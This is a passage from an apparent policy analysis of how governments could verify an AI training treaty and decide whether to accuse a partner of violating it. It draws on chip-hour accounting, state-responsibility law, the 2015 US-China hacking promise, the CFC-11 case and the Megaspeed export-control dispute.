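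Once a treaty is in force, ambiguous evidence also gives a government that would rather not accuse its partner a way to avoid doing so. It can demand a standard of proof that dual-use evidence will not meet. For example, it can accept the intelligence report's 50 per cent estimate, note that the operator has offered a plausible explanation, and ask for more analysis. Meanwhile, the treaty's old opponents, who used to stress the limits of monitoring, now have reason to emphasize the evidence it has produced.

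Gallagher and Daley discuss the standard for accepting a treaty, so applying their point to accusations is an inference. But Roberts noticed something similar when governments preferred arguing about American evidence to acting on it. Agreeing in advance on what counts as a breach would make such arguments harder but would not prevent them.

### What inspectors and on-site equipment could add

Researchers who study AI verification reply that the evidence is this ambiguous only from outside the data centre, and that a treaty could put inspectors and equipment inside. Responding to Vaynman and Volpe, Harack and colleagues argue that earlier work judged AI verification politically infeasible without considering privacy-protecting technology. If a monitor can confirm that a computation followed the rules without seeing its contents, inspections become less dangerous, even for a technology in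 use everywhere. AI compute would then resemble nuclear technology, whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart but which states have let inspectors examine.

The simplest combination is chip records and inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Operators would then account for how they had used each chip's time.

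In the invented case, 50,000 chips running for ten weeks provide 84 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 69 million chip-hours. If inspectors could confirm that customers had used more than about 15 million chip-hours, or 18 per cent of the total, the site could not have completed such a run by itself. But two sites of this size, each with 60 per cent of its chip-hours unaccounted for, would together have 101 million unaccounted chip-hours, more than enough for the run. The accounts of chip use therefore have to cover most of a country's AI chips.

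Inspectors also need a way to check that the accounts are true. In one scheme from Harack and colleagues, devices on the network make a cryptographic commitment to the data passing through it. This is a short string of characters that can later be used to check the data but doesn't reveal them. The operator later submits the data to a neutral data centre that both governments have inspected. Computers there check whether the data match the commitment and whether the work complied with the treaty, and only the result leaves the building. Honest sites would seldom produce a mismatch.

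*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines such devices with other sources of evidence in six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. States could fairly soon set up the layers that rely on people, but these work less well if the violator needs only a few loyal accomplices. Violators will probably be able to circumvent the hardware layers until engineers solve a long list of research problems.

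Estimates of how soon all this could be ready vary by component:

- **Inspections and chip counts** could start immediately if governments granted access, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.
- **Devices outside the chips** might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install, in Harack and colleagues' estimate. According to *Mechanisms*, engineers could probably design and test one type of secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.
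- **New features inside the chips** would take several years, because manufacturers would have to produce new chips and these would have to replace the old ones.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. The five years begin only when governments commit to the work. In August 2026, Daley still called it conjecture that monitoring could protect secrets from a hostile state.

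*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, although only a few serious attempts to cheat have tested them. But each of those systems grew out of a weaker one. Earlier inspections focused on sites that states had declared, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite them. If AI monitoring develops the same way, governments will face their first suspected violations while it is still weak.

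All three reports on AI verification mostly leave responses to violations outside their scope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* comes closest to addressing the ministers' problem, listing increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous findings. The monitor could ask for clarification, investigate the suspect site, request more intrusive access, or demand that the operator switch off its chips while the inquiry continues. It could also seek a partial penalty, so that a state could not gain from repeated ambiguous violations.

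The shutdown would be especially useful in the hypothetical case, because the run could not finish while ministers waited for better evidence. But it would be expensive for an innocent operator, and some government would have to be willing to demand it. Even then, complete and authentic logs would show only what the chips had computed, not whether the partner's government had ordered the run or known about it.

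## Private firms standing between a state and a violation

Governments build nuclear weapons mostly through their own ministries, armed forces and laboratories. Contractors may run some sites, but the state owns the fissile material, so an inspector who finds a secret enrichment plant rarely has to work out who owns it. In frontier AI, companies own most of the chips, employ most of the researchers and keep the finished models. Firms such as Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek also have commercial reasons to start a large training run without government prompting. Even if the ministers in the invented case became certain that an undeclared run had happened, they would still have to decide whether to blame the partner government or the company that owned the data centre.

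The evidence on how governments would decide whether to hold a partner responsible for a private firm's violation comes from the general law on when states are responsible for private acts, and from two cases outside AI: a US-Chinese promise to stop commercial hacking, and the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

### What the partner can reply

The partner could respond to the 70 megawatts by saying that the company acted alone. To rebut this, the accuser has to link the run to the state through an order, a contract, a payment or an official who approved it. Satellites and power meters cannot show this link. Intercepted messages or an informant might, but the accuser could lose the source by publishing what they revealed.

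The partner could say instead that the company broke national law too, and that the police are investigating. This concedes that the run happened, but the accuser still has to show that the government knew or should have known about it and could have stopped it. The accuser will probably also have to wait to find out whether the investigation is genuine, and that delay helps a partner who wants the run to finish.

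A third reply is that the work was commercial. This is no defence under a treaty that requires a declaration for every run above 10²⁶ operations, whatever its purpose. It would be a strong defence under a treaty that limited only military AI, because the accuser would have to prove that someone intended to use a general-purpose model for military purposes.

### When a state answers for a company

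The usual rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a UN body of legal experts. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001 without turning them into a treaty, though courts treat much of the text as customary law, which binds states generally. A state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. What a private company does is normally not attributable to any state, but there are exceptions:

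- **State organs** (Article 4). The acts of a ministry, an army or a city government are the state's acts, even when an official exceeds his authority.
- **Public authority** (Article 5). The same holds for a body outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, as long as it is acting in that capacity. A private company that runs a prison is the standard kind of example.
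- **Direction or control** (Article 8). A private act is attributable if the state instructed the company to carry it out, or directed or controlled that particular conduct.
- **Adoption** (Article 11). A state also answers for a private act that it afterwards acknowledges and adopts as its own.

Most disputes about AI companies would depend on whether the state directed or controlled the company's conduct, and the test is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that this did not make it responsible for their abuses. To be responsible, the United States would have had to control the operations in which the abuses took place. By the same reasoning, subsidising a developer or giving it cheap electricity does not amount to directing its training runs. Owning the company is not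 enough either, according to the International Law Commission's commentary, unless the state uses its ownership to bring about the act.

Chinese law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, and the Defense Production Act gives the US president wide powers over companies. Either government could therefore have ordered a firm to commit a violation, but these laws are not proof that it used its power over a particular data centre.

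To adopt a private group's conduct as its own, a state must do more than quietly approve of it. In the Tehran hostage case of 1980, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the continuing occupation of the US embassy because Iran's leaders had publicly endorsed the militants' actions. If a defence ministry started using a model from an undeclared training run, that would be strong evidence of its involvement, but it might not count as adoption in the legal sense.

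Applied to the organisations that might carry out a forbidden run, the rules give roughly these results:

| Who carried out the run | Likely position in law | What the accuser would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A defence or security ministry's own laboratory | State organ | That the run took place there |
| A state-backed laboratory, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, or a US national laboratory that a contractor manages | Depends on its legal status and on who set the task | Its founding statute or management contract, and who commissioned the run |
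| A private developer with government customers | Private, unless the state ordered this run | An instruction that covers the run itself |
| A cloud firm renting out chips | Private, and possibly unaware of what the customer was computing | Who the customer was, and then the customer's link to a state |
| A foreign subsidiary | Private; the host state has the main duty to police it | That the parent company's government directed the run, or that the host knew of it |

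Subsidiaries could be the hardest to deal with. If a Chinese company's subsidiary trains a model in Malaysia on chips that it rents from an American cloud firm, the accuser could direct its complaint at China, Malaysia or the United States. Malaysia, the only one of the three with police at the site, may not have signed the treaty. Similar questions about ownership and location surround Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of AI chips.

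China would face the same difficulties if it suspected a banned training run in Texas. The US government could say that the company was private and that it had not known about the run. Leading American developers do sell to the Defense Department, but a contract to supply a finished model would not show that the government had ordered the company to train another one in secret. The US government could also say that the company had broken national law, but only if Congress had passed a law against such runs.

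Getting attribution wrong can also put the accuser in breach of the law. A state may answer a breach with countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise be unlawful. According to the cyber law guide published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong government commits a wrongful act itself, even if its mistake was reasonable. This raises F, the harm from a false accusation in the earlier calculation. A government that only states its suspicions doesn't face this legal risk.

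### The duty to prevent harm

A state can also be at fault for what it failed to stop. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. It said that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights.

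The duty requires reasonable effort, so a government that did not know of the violation and had no reason to know has not broken it. A breach of this duty is still much easier for an accuser to show than state direction or control of the firm. A private warning makes it easier still, because once the ambassador has delivered a note about the data centre, the partner can no longer say it was unaware. The case is weaker if an undeclared training run has not yet harmed anyone, so treaty drafters would have to write the duty in explicitly.

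They could go further and make each state answerable for every large run on its territory. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 set a precedent by making states responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company conducts them.

Whether ministers should accuse the partner can depend on whose acts the treaty covers. They put the probability that a run took place at 70 per cent. If the treaty makes the partner answerable for any run on its territory, the probability of a violation is also 0.7. This is above the baseline accusation threshold of 0.58, so they should accuse. Suppose instead that the treaty covers only the state's own acts, and ministers see a 60 per cent chance that the state directed the run, if there was one. The probability of a violation is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, well below the threshold. They would need to be about 82 per cent sure of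 the state's role to reach it.

### The promise of September 2015

The closest precedent is the hacking promise that the United States and China made during Xi Jinping's state visit in 2015. On 25 September, Obama (2015) announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer. The White House text, which Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* reproduces, also committed each side to cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrime and curb malicious activity coming from its territory, and to report back on the results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, a high-level dialogue was to meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well each side had answered these requests.

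The ban covered only theft intended to give companies a competitive advantage, not spying for national security. An AI violator might offer a commercial excuse, whereas here the innocent explanation was that the state wanted the secrets for itself. Goldsmith and Williams (2017), in *The Chinese Hacking Indictments and the Frail "Norm" Against Commercial Espionage*, point out that China's official idea of national security includes economic security, and doubt that the two governments ever agreed on what the words meant. The promise was also not legally binding.

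Two years later a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged three men connected with Boyusec, a company in Guangzhou that presented itself as a cybersecurity firm. *United States of America v. Wu Yingzhuo* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2017) describes thefts from Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble between 2011 and May 2017. The largest, 407 gigabytes from Siemens, ended in August 2015, just before the promise. The Trimble thefts came after it. According to the indictment, one of the men took designs, market research and production costs on 11 January 2016 for a new positioning product that "had no military applications". Prosecutors seem to have chosen that detail, among others, to match the terms of the promise, but they did not mention the Chinese government.

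The Washington Free Beacon reported in November 2016 that Boyusec was a front for Chinese intelligence, and in May 2017 the security company Recorded Future concluded that it was working for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The Justice Department filed its charges under seal on 13 September 2017. In October it used its dialogue with China to ask for help investigating Boyusec and stopping its activities. A department spokesperson told CyberScoop that it received "no meaningful response" (*DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*). The department unsealed the charges on 27 November, and the spokesperson repeated that the indictment did not say the men charged had worked for the Chinese government.

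By then there was no company left to investigate, because Boyusec had disbanded and left the Chinese company register on 17 November, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Hacking* (2017). A foreign ministry spokesman said that he was not aware of the situation and that China opposed hacking in any form.

The official accusation came on 20 December 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* described a hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, with victims in at least 12 countries. Rosenstein, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, told reporters that the activity "violates the commitment that China made". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen (2018) were more careful,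 writing in *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers* the same day that the United States "is concerned that this activity violates" the promise. HSToday reported that China's foreign ministry demanded that Washington stop its "slanderous smears".

### How far the contractors delayed the accusation

The use of contractors explains only part of the nearly three-year delay between the Trimble theft and Rosenstein's statement. The two men charged in December 2018 also worked for a private company, Huaying Haitai, but this time the Justice Department openly tied them to the ministry's Tianjin bureau. A company in between was in principle no less of an obstacle than before. Washington either had better evidence or was more willing to use it, and the public documents do not show which.

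An accusation could also have endangered a deal that seemed to be partly working. CyberScoop noted that experts generally agreed in 2017 that Chinese commercial hacking had fallen substantially since the promise. By December 2018 this reason for holding back had weakened. The reporter Eric Geller wrote that security researchers and US intelligence officials had been saying for months that the deal was dead. If his report was accurate, some officials had reached that conclusion well before the government announced it.

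Allies were also slow to assign blame publicly. The British authorities published technical advice on the same hacking campaign in April 2017, but named parts of the Chinese government as responsible only 20 months later, in the UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign* (2018). The Australian Government stated in *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018) that it attributes cyber incidents publicly "when it is in our interests to do so".

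Boyusec's private status clearly did give Washington an option short of accusing China. It could charge three people and describe conduct that closely matched what China had promised not to do, without mentioning the Chinese state. Goldsmith and Williams concluded from the indictment that China was either breaking the deal or exploiting its ambiguities. Any attentive reader could have done the same, but the US government didn't have to say so for another year.

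Later American accusations were blunter. In 2020 Demers, in *Assistant Attorney General John C. Demers Remarks for Press Conference*, accused China of giving a "safe haven" to hackers who worked partly for their own profit. This charge of failing to prevent harm applies whether or not an official ordered each theft. In another indictment, against hackers at the front company Hainan Xiandun, the U.S. Department of Justice expressly noted that some of the alleged thefts came after Xi's commitment.

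The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Haibo* (2024), unsealed in March 2025, gives the fullest account of how such contractors work. It charges eight employees of the Shanghai-registered company i-Soon and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, the national police. I-Soon allegedly worked with at least 43 state security and police bureaus and billed them about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) describes the contractors as giving Beijing "a layer of plausible deniability".

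I-Soon's targets were mostly dissidents, news organisations, religious groups and governments, so the case does not show a breach of the 2015 promise, which covered commercial secrets. But i-Soon carried out some of the hacks on its own initiative and then tried to sell the results to the ministries. An AI company could likewise train a forbidden model and then sell it to the state. The rule on direction or control would not apply, because no official would have ordered the training run. The bureaus also sometimes acted independently of one another. That is no legal excuse, because a provincial bureau is as much a state organ as a ministry, but it would let leaders in the capital say truthfully that they had not known.

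All of these cases rest on American charges that China denies, and most of the defendants have never appeared in court, though that may be changing slightly. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, reported that Italian authorities had arrested an alleged contract hacker named Xu, who faced nine US charges. His employer was probably a front company too.

### The factories in Shandong and Hebei

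The accusers fared much better in a case under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. One of these chemicals is CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. Countries had agreed to stop producing it by 2010 and had reported almost no production since 2006.

Somebody was evidently still making CFC-11. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that its concentration in the air had declined steadily from 2002 to 2012, but then only about half as fast. Using a simple model, they estimated the extra emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000, above an earlier average of 54,000. Changes in atmospheric circulation could explain up to half of the apparent rise, but not the growing difference in concentration between the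 northern and southern hemispheres. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely source of so much gas. In Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 had begun to arrive together with other industrial gases typical of eastern Asia.

Montzka and colleagues wrote cautiously that the findings suggested unreported production, "inconsistent with" the Protocol, and they named a region, not a country. NOAA's *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), a fact sheet from the US agency that employed several of them, called the rise unexpected and accused nobody. But Ross Salawitch, an outside scientist, described it as "rogue production" to the Associated Press (2018). The caution of Montzka's team and NOAA was reasonable, because nobody had yet located the source.

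In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China by combining measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how wind carries pollution. According to the researchers' own account in Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, emissions from the region were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. That rise is about half of the central estimate for the whole world.

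The measurements could not show which industry was responsible. But according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, campaigners and the New York Times had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reports that emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the roughly 7,200 tonnes a year emitted before 2013.

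The fall came after both the publicity and the closures, and air samples cannot separate their effects. Still, the violation stopped without a change of regime, which Roberts had seldom found in arms control. It probably helped that the Protocol limits each country's total production, so illegal output counts against the country whoever owns the factory. Nobody had to prove that an official had ordered it. China could blame the companies, close them and return to compliance without admitting that the state had cheated.

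Two other features made speaking out easier. The evidence came from air that anyone can sample, so publishing it exposed no secret source, and scientists published it before any government had to take a position. The evidence still came late, about five years after emissions began to rise. The Conversation (2019) attributed the delay partly to gaps in the monitoring network, which is a failure to detect rather than a reluctance to accuse.

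### When a company to blame makes speaking easier

A government alleging a violation of an AI agreement could try the same approach, by complaining about the company and inviting the partner to deal with it. Suppose this halves K, the harm from any accusation, from its baseline of 10 to 5, because the partner loses less face. Suppose it also raises r, the chance of reversing the violation, from 0.4 to 0.6, because the partner can comply without confessing. The threshold then falls from 0.58 to 0.32, so even the analyst who put the probability at 44 per cent would favour raising the complaint.

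This works only if the partner is willing to stop the run. Beijing presumably gained little from some foam makers' savings on materials, but a government may want a frontier model very much. A government that ordered the run can close one company and move the work to another. With r at 0.2, the threshold is 0.96 even though K is still only 5. The accuser usually doesn't know whether its partner is willing to stop the run.

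The accusing government can learn something by asking for things an uninvolved government could easily provide, such as an immediate halt to the run, the chip logs and interviews with the staff. Refusal would not prove that the state had ordered the run. But if the treaty obliged its members to answer such requests by a deadline, refusal would itself be a violation, which the accuser could announce without revealing any intelligence. The 2015 deal came close to imposing such an obligation. China's silence about Boyusec was easier to establish than its control of the firm, and the Justice Department mentioned that silence in public at a time when it would not mention the ministry.

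The deadline would have to be short. The Justice Department took 75 days to go from sealed charges to public ones, longer than the ten-week training run in the hypothetical case. Closing a foam factory stops its emissions no matter when it happens, but a company that has finished training a model can copy it before the police arrive. A partner that wanted the model could let the run finish, then fine the company and report that it had enforced the treaty.

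## Commercial ties with the suspected violator

Even when ministers know whom to blame, they have to consider how an accusation would affect their own economy. The partner may supply minerals that their factories need, or buy their aircraft and chips. In the earlier calculation, lost trade is part of K, the harm an accuser suffers even when the charge is true. Evidence on how much this matters comes from trade statistics, research on trade disputes and especially how the US has enforced its rules on AI chip sales.

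### How trade discourages an accusation

The partner can retaliate. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). In December 2024 China banned exports of some critical minerals to the United States in response to tighter American chip rules, and in 2025 its export controls helped force Washington to back down in a trade war. Beijing suspended the ban that November as part of a truce, so it could later punish the United States just by letting the suspension lapse. A partner can also cancel orders or shut foreign companies out of its market.

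Companies in the accusing country may also lobby their government not to confront the suspected violator. Stopping a secret training run benefits everyone a little, but the losses from a trade dispute fall heavily on a few exporters. Those exporters know their losses better than ministers do, and have reason to exaggerate them.

The partner can encourage this lobbying by pressuring a particular firm. In December 2024, Chinese regulators opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. Fortune (2024) linked the case to Beijing's search for bargaining leverage before Donald Trump's return to office.

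Small changes in the expected retaliation can decide whether a government makes an accusation. Suppose the baseline K of 10 consists of 4 for diplomatic damage and 6 for a 15 per cent chance of retaliation that would do 40 units of harm. If ministers raise their estimate of that chance to 30 per cent, K rises to 16 and the accusation threshold rises from 0.58 to 0.69, just below the 70 per cent probability they assign to a violation. At a 35 per cent chance of retaliation, the threshold is 0.73 and they stay silent. If they put the chance of retaliation above 70 per cent, no amount of evidence would lead them to accuse the partner. Expecting retaliation can keep ministers silent even if the partner never threatens it.

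### How much less Washington and Moscow traded

During the Cold War, an American president who accused Moscow of cheating had little trade to lose. The table compares US trade with the Soviet Union in 1979, when the two countries signed the second strategic arms treaty (SALT II), to US trade with China in 2024.

| Goods trade | United States and Soviet Union, 1979 | United States and China, 2024 |
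|---|---|---|
| US exports | About $3.6 billion | About $144 billion |
| US imports | About $0.9 billion | About $439 billion |
| Share of all US goods trade | About 1 per cent | About 11 per cent |

After adjusting for inflation, trade with China was about 30 times as large. It fell in 2025 as tariffs rose but was still far larger than trade with the Soviet Union had ever been.

Even the small American trade with the Soviet Union had a lobby behind it, because most of the exports were farm products. President Jimmy Carter stopped much of the grain trade in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Farmers objected, and Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo the following year. In August 1983 his administration signed a new agreement to sell Moscow at least 9 million tonnes of grain a year. Five months later it sent Congress a report accusing the Soviet Union of violating several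 arms control agreements. Reagan could therefore protect grain exports and accuse the buyer at nearly the same time, but the Soviet Union needed the grain and had few ways to retaliate economically.

### Research on the fear of retaliation

Trade law offers many more cases than arms control. A US industry that thinks foreign competitors are selling below a fair price can name their countries in an antidumping petition and ask the government to impose extra duties. In *Antidumping and Retaliation Threats*, Blonigen and Bown (2003) used a statistical model to study which countries US industries named in cases from 1980 to 1998 and what the government then decided.

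They found signs that the threat of retaliation affected both decisions. Industries were less likely to name a country that could answer with antidumping duties on their own exports. The government was also less inclined to impose duties on countries that could retaliate through the world trading system's dispute procedures.

These results support both routes, but antidumping cases are purely commercial. The prospect of losing some exports may deter a government more easily when it is protecting a few steel mills' profits than when it fears a rival's secret AI programme.

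In *Paying a Visit*, Fuchs and Klann (2013) examined whether China punishes political offence through trade. They used data on exports to China from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008 to see what happened after a country's leaders received the Dalai Lama, whom Beijing regards as a separatist. Exports fell after meetings at the highest political level, but only in the years when Hu Jintao led China, and the effect disappeared within two years. If an accusation over AI had a similar effect, the accusing country would lose some exports for a year or two. A country could bear that loss, but a minister who faces an election in that time may find it harder to accept.

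The European Union's dispute over Chinese electric cars shows how a government can act when its companies would rather it didn't. The European Commission opened an anti-subsidy investigation in October 2023 without waiting for a complaint from carmakers, several of which had large businesses in China. China then opened investigations into European brandy, pork and dairy products. When the 27 member governments voted a year later on whether to impose duties on the cars, ten were in favor, five were against and twelve abstained. Germany, whose carmakers had the most to lose in China, voted against. The Commission imposed the duties anyway, because EU rules allowed this unless a large enough majority objected.

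### Nvidia's business in China

Since 2022, the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia has tried to keep as much of the Chinese market as it can, partly by designing weaker chips that comply with the rules.

In April 2025 the Trump administration was ready to restrict the H20, then the most advanced AI chip that American firms could legally sell to China. It put the plan on hold after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. This account comes from two unnamed sources in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). One of them said that Nvidia had promised new investment in American data centres. But the following week Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China.

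By August the administration had changed course again, and The New York Times (2025) reported that the government would take a cut of Nvidia's and AMD's AI chip sales to China. In December, Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200. Roy (2025) reports in *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry* that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' China committee, asked for an explanation and warned that the decision could undercut America's strategic advantage.

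Nvidia also makes a strategic argument for selling chips to China. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Huang persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips keeps it dependent on American technology and discourages it from developing its own. It also reports that Washington attached a 25 per cent tariff to the H200 sales. The tariff gives the government a direct financial interest in continuing the sales, whatever it thinks of the strategic argument.

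Nvidia has also courted the president in other ways. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Huang about a $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom, according to the transcript *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). The donation does not show that Nvidia changed any decision.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-documented clash between these commercial interests and enforcement involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). US officials suspected the company of passing restricted chips on to China. At the time, Chinese companies could generally rent the same chips in foreign data centres without breaking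 US rules. Investigators therefore could not prove a violation just by showing that Megaspeed had Chinese customers, and had to find out where the chips were.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official account in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected the company's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

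A week earlier, on 9 November, The New York Times had described the handover less favourably. According to the opening of its report, quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), investigators had been working for months when their inquiry suddenly stopped in late 2025. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that Nvidia's general counsel had emailed the investigators in August 2025. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case.

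Other details make it less clear that Nvidia caused the halt. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which summarizes the newspaper's account, the investigators refused to meet Nvidia, Kessler told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book", and Commerce later paused its work because the Justice Department asked it to. Prosecutors often ask regulators to stand aside so that two inquiries don't interfere with each other. In October 2025, about two months after the email, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* still described the Commerce investigation as active. The email shows that Nvidia had access to senior officials, but not that it got the investigation stopped.

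Singapore was also investigating Megaspeed. It asked the United States for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance", according to a Washington Post report that Public Trust Tracker cites. If so, the United States was slow to share evidence even with a government already investigating the company.

In their joint statement, Commerce and Justice defended their record by noting that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six other investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. These charges are good evidence that the administration did not ignore smuggling altogether, but they don't show how many cases officials dropped. On 3 December, unnamed insiders alleged in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* that cases had "died inside Commerce". As of 1 December, prosecutors had announced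 no charges over Megaspeed itself.

### The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed

Even without a conviction, the Commerce Department can add a foreign company to its Entity List, which bars American firms from selling it controlled goods unless they have a licence. There is a stronger case that officials held back such a listing for commercial reasons than that Nvidia stopped the investigation.

According to Caputo and Curi, Trump approved action in May, August and November 2026 against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. They cite six unnamed sources who heard the discussions or were briefed on them. On 5 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the heads of the State Department, the Pentagon and the US trade office pressed Lutnick to act. The group took the dispute to Trump, and Lutnick warned that the restrictions "will start a trade war with China". The others replied that China was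 already doing what he feared. Trump told them to go ahead, but outside the Oval Office Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

Two senior officials have since confirmed parts of this account on the record. On 13 November, Bessent told an interviewer that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the trade office had wanted to put Megaspeed on the list "for months" (Rupar, 2026). He added that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Three days later, Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." The delay is well established, but Lutnick's warning of a trade war, which would explain the delay, is reported only by unnamed sources. Most of them probably belonged to the side that wanted to act.

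The earlier comparison of ministries was based on the assumption that the one with more influence over the leader would prevail. If the unnamed sources are right, the leader sided with the security officials three times, but nothing happened because the department that feared a trade war also controlled the paperwork. Under an AI treaty, it would therefore matter which ministry drafts an accusation.

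The need for secrecy is a weaker explanation for the delay. Keeping an investigation secret can prevent a company from destroying evidence, but Megaspeed had known about this one since the site visit in June 2025, and newspapers covered the case that October. Prosecutors might still have worried that a public listing would complicate a trial. Commerce may also have thought a listing less urgent once Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

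The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List on 23 November, including Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore), which belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Megaspeed had by then been in the news for two weeks, partly because of unproven allegations that a former executive had worked for Chinese intelligence. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not claim that any diversion had taken place. Officials could have met this low standard of proof much earlier. The department had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). That gap of more than a year roughly matches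 the length of the trade truce with China, which suggests that officials were avoiding listings in general, not only protecting one company.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia denies knowingly supplying smugglers. Huang (2026) told senators in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he accepted at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Lutnick may soon give his own account, as the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

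### How far the case resembles a treaty violation

The Megaspeed case is only an analogy for covert AI work under a treaty, because export controls are American rules that China never agreed to. The suspected violator is also a Singapore company, not a state, so the United States could blacklist it without accusing any government.

Accusing Beijing of violating the treaty would presumably cause a bigger quarrel than blacklisting a little-known chip buyer, so trade might discourage the accusation even more. But officials would find it harder to leave an undeclared frontier training run off the agenda for six months, because the danger would be greater and other parties to the treaty would be watching.

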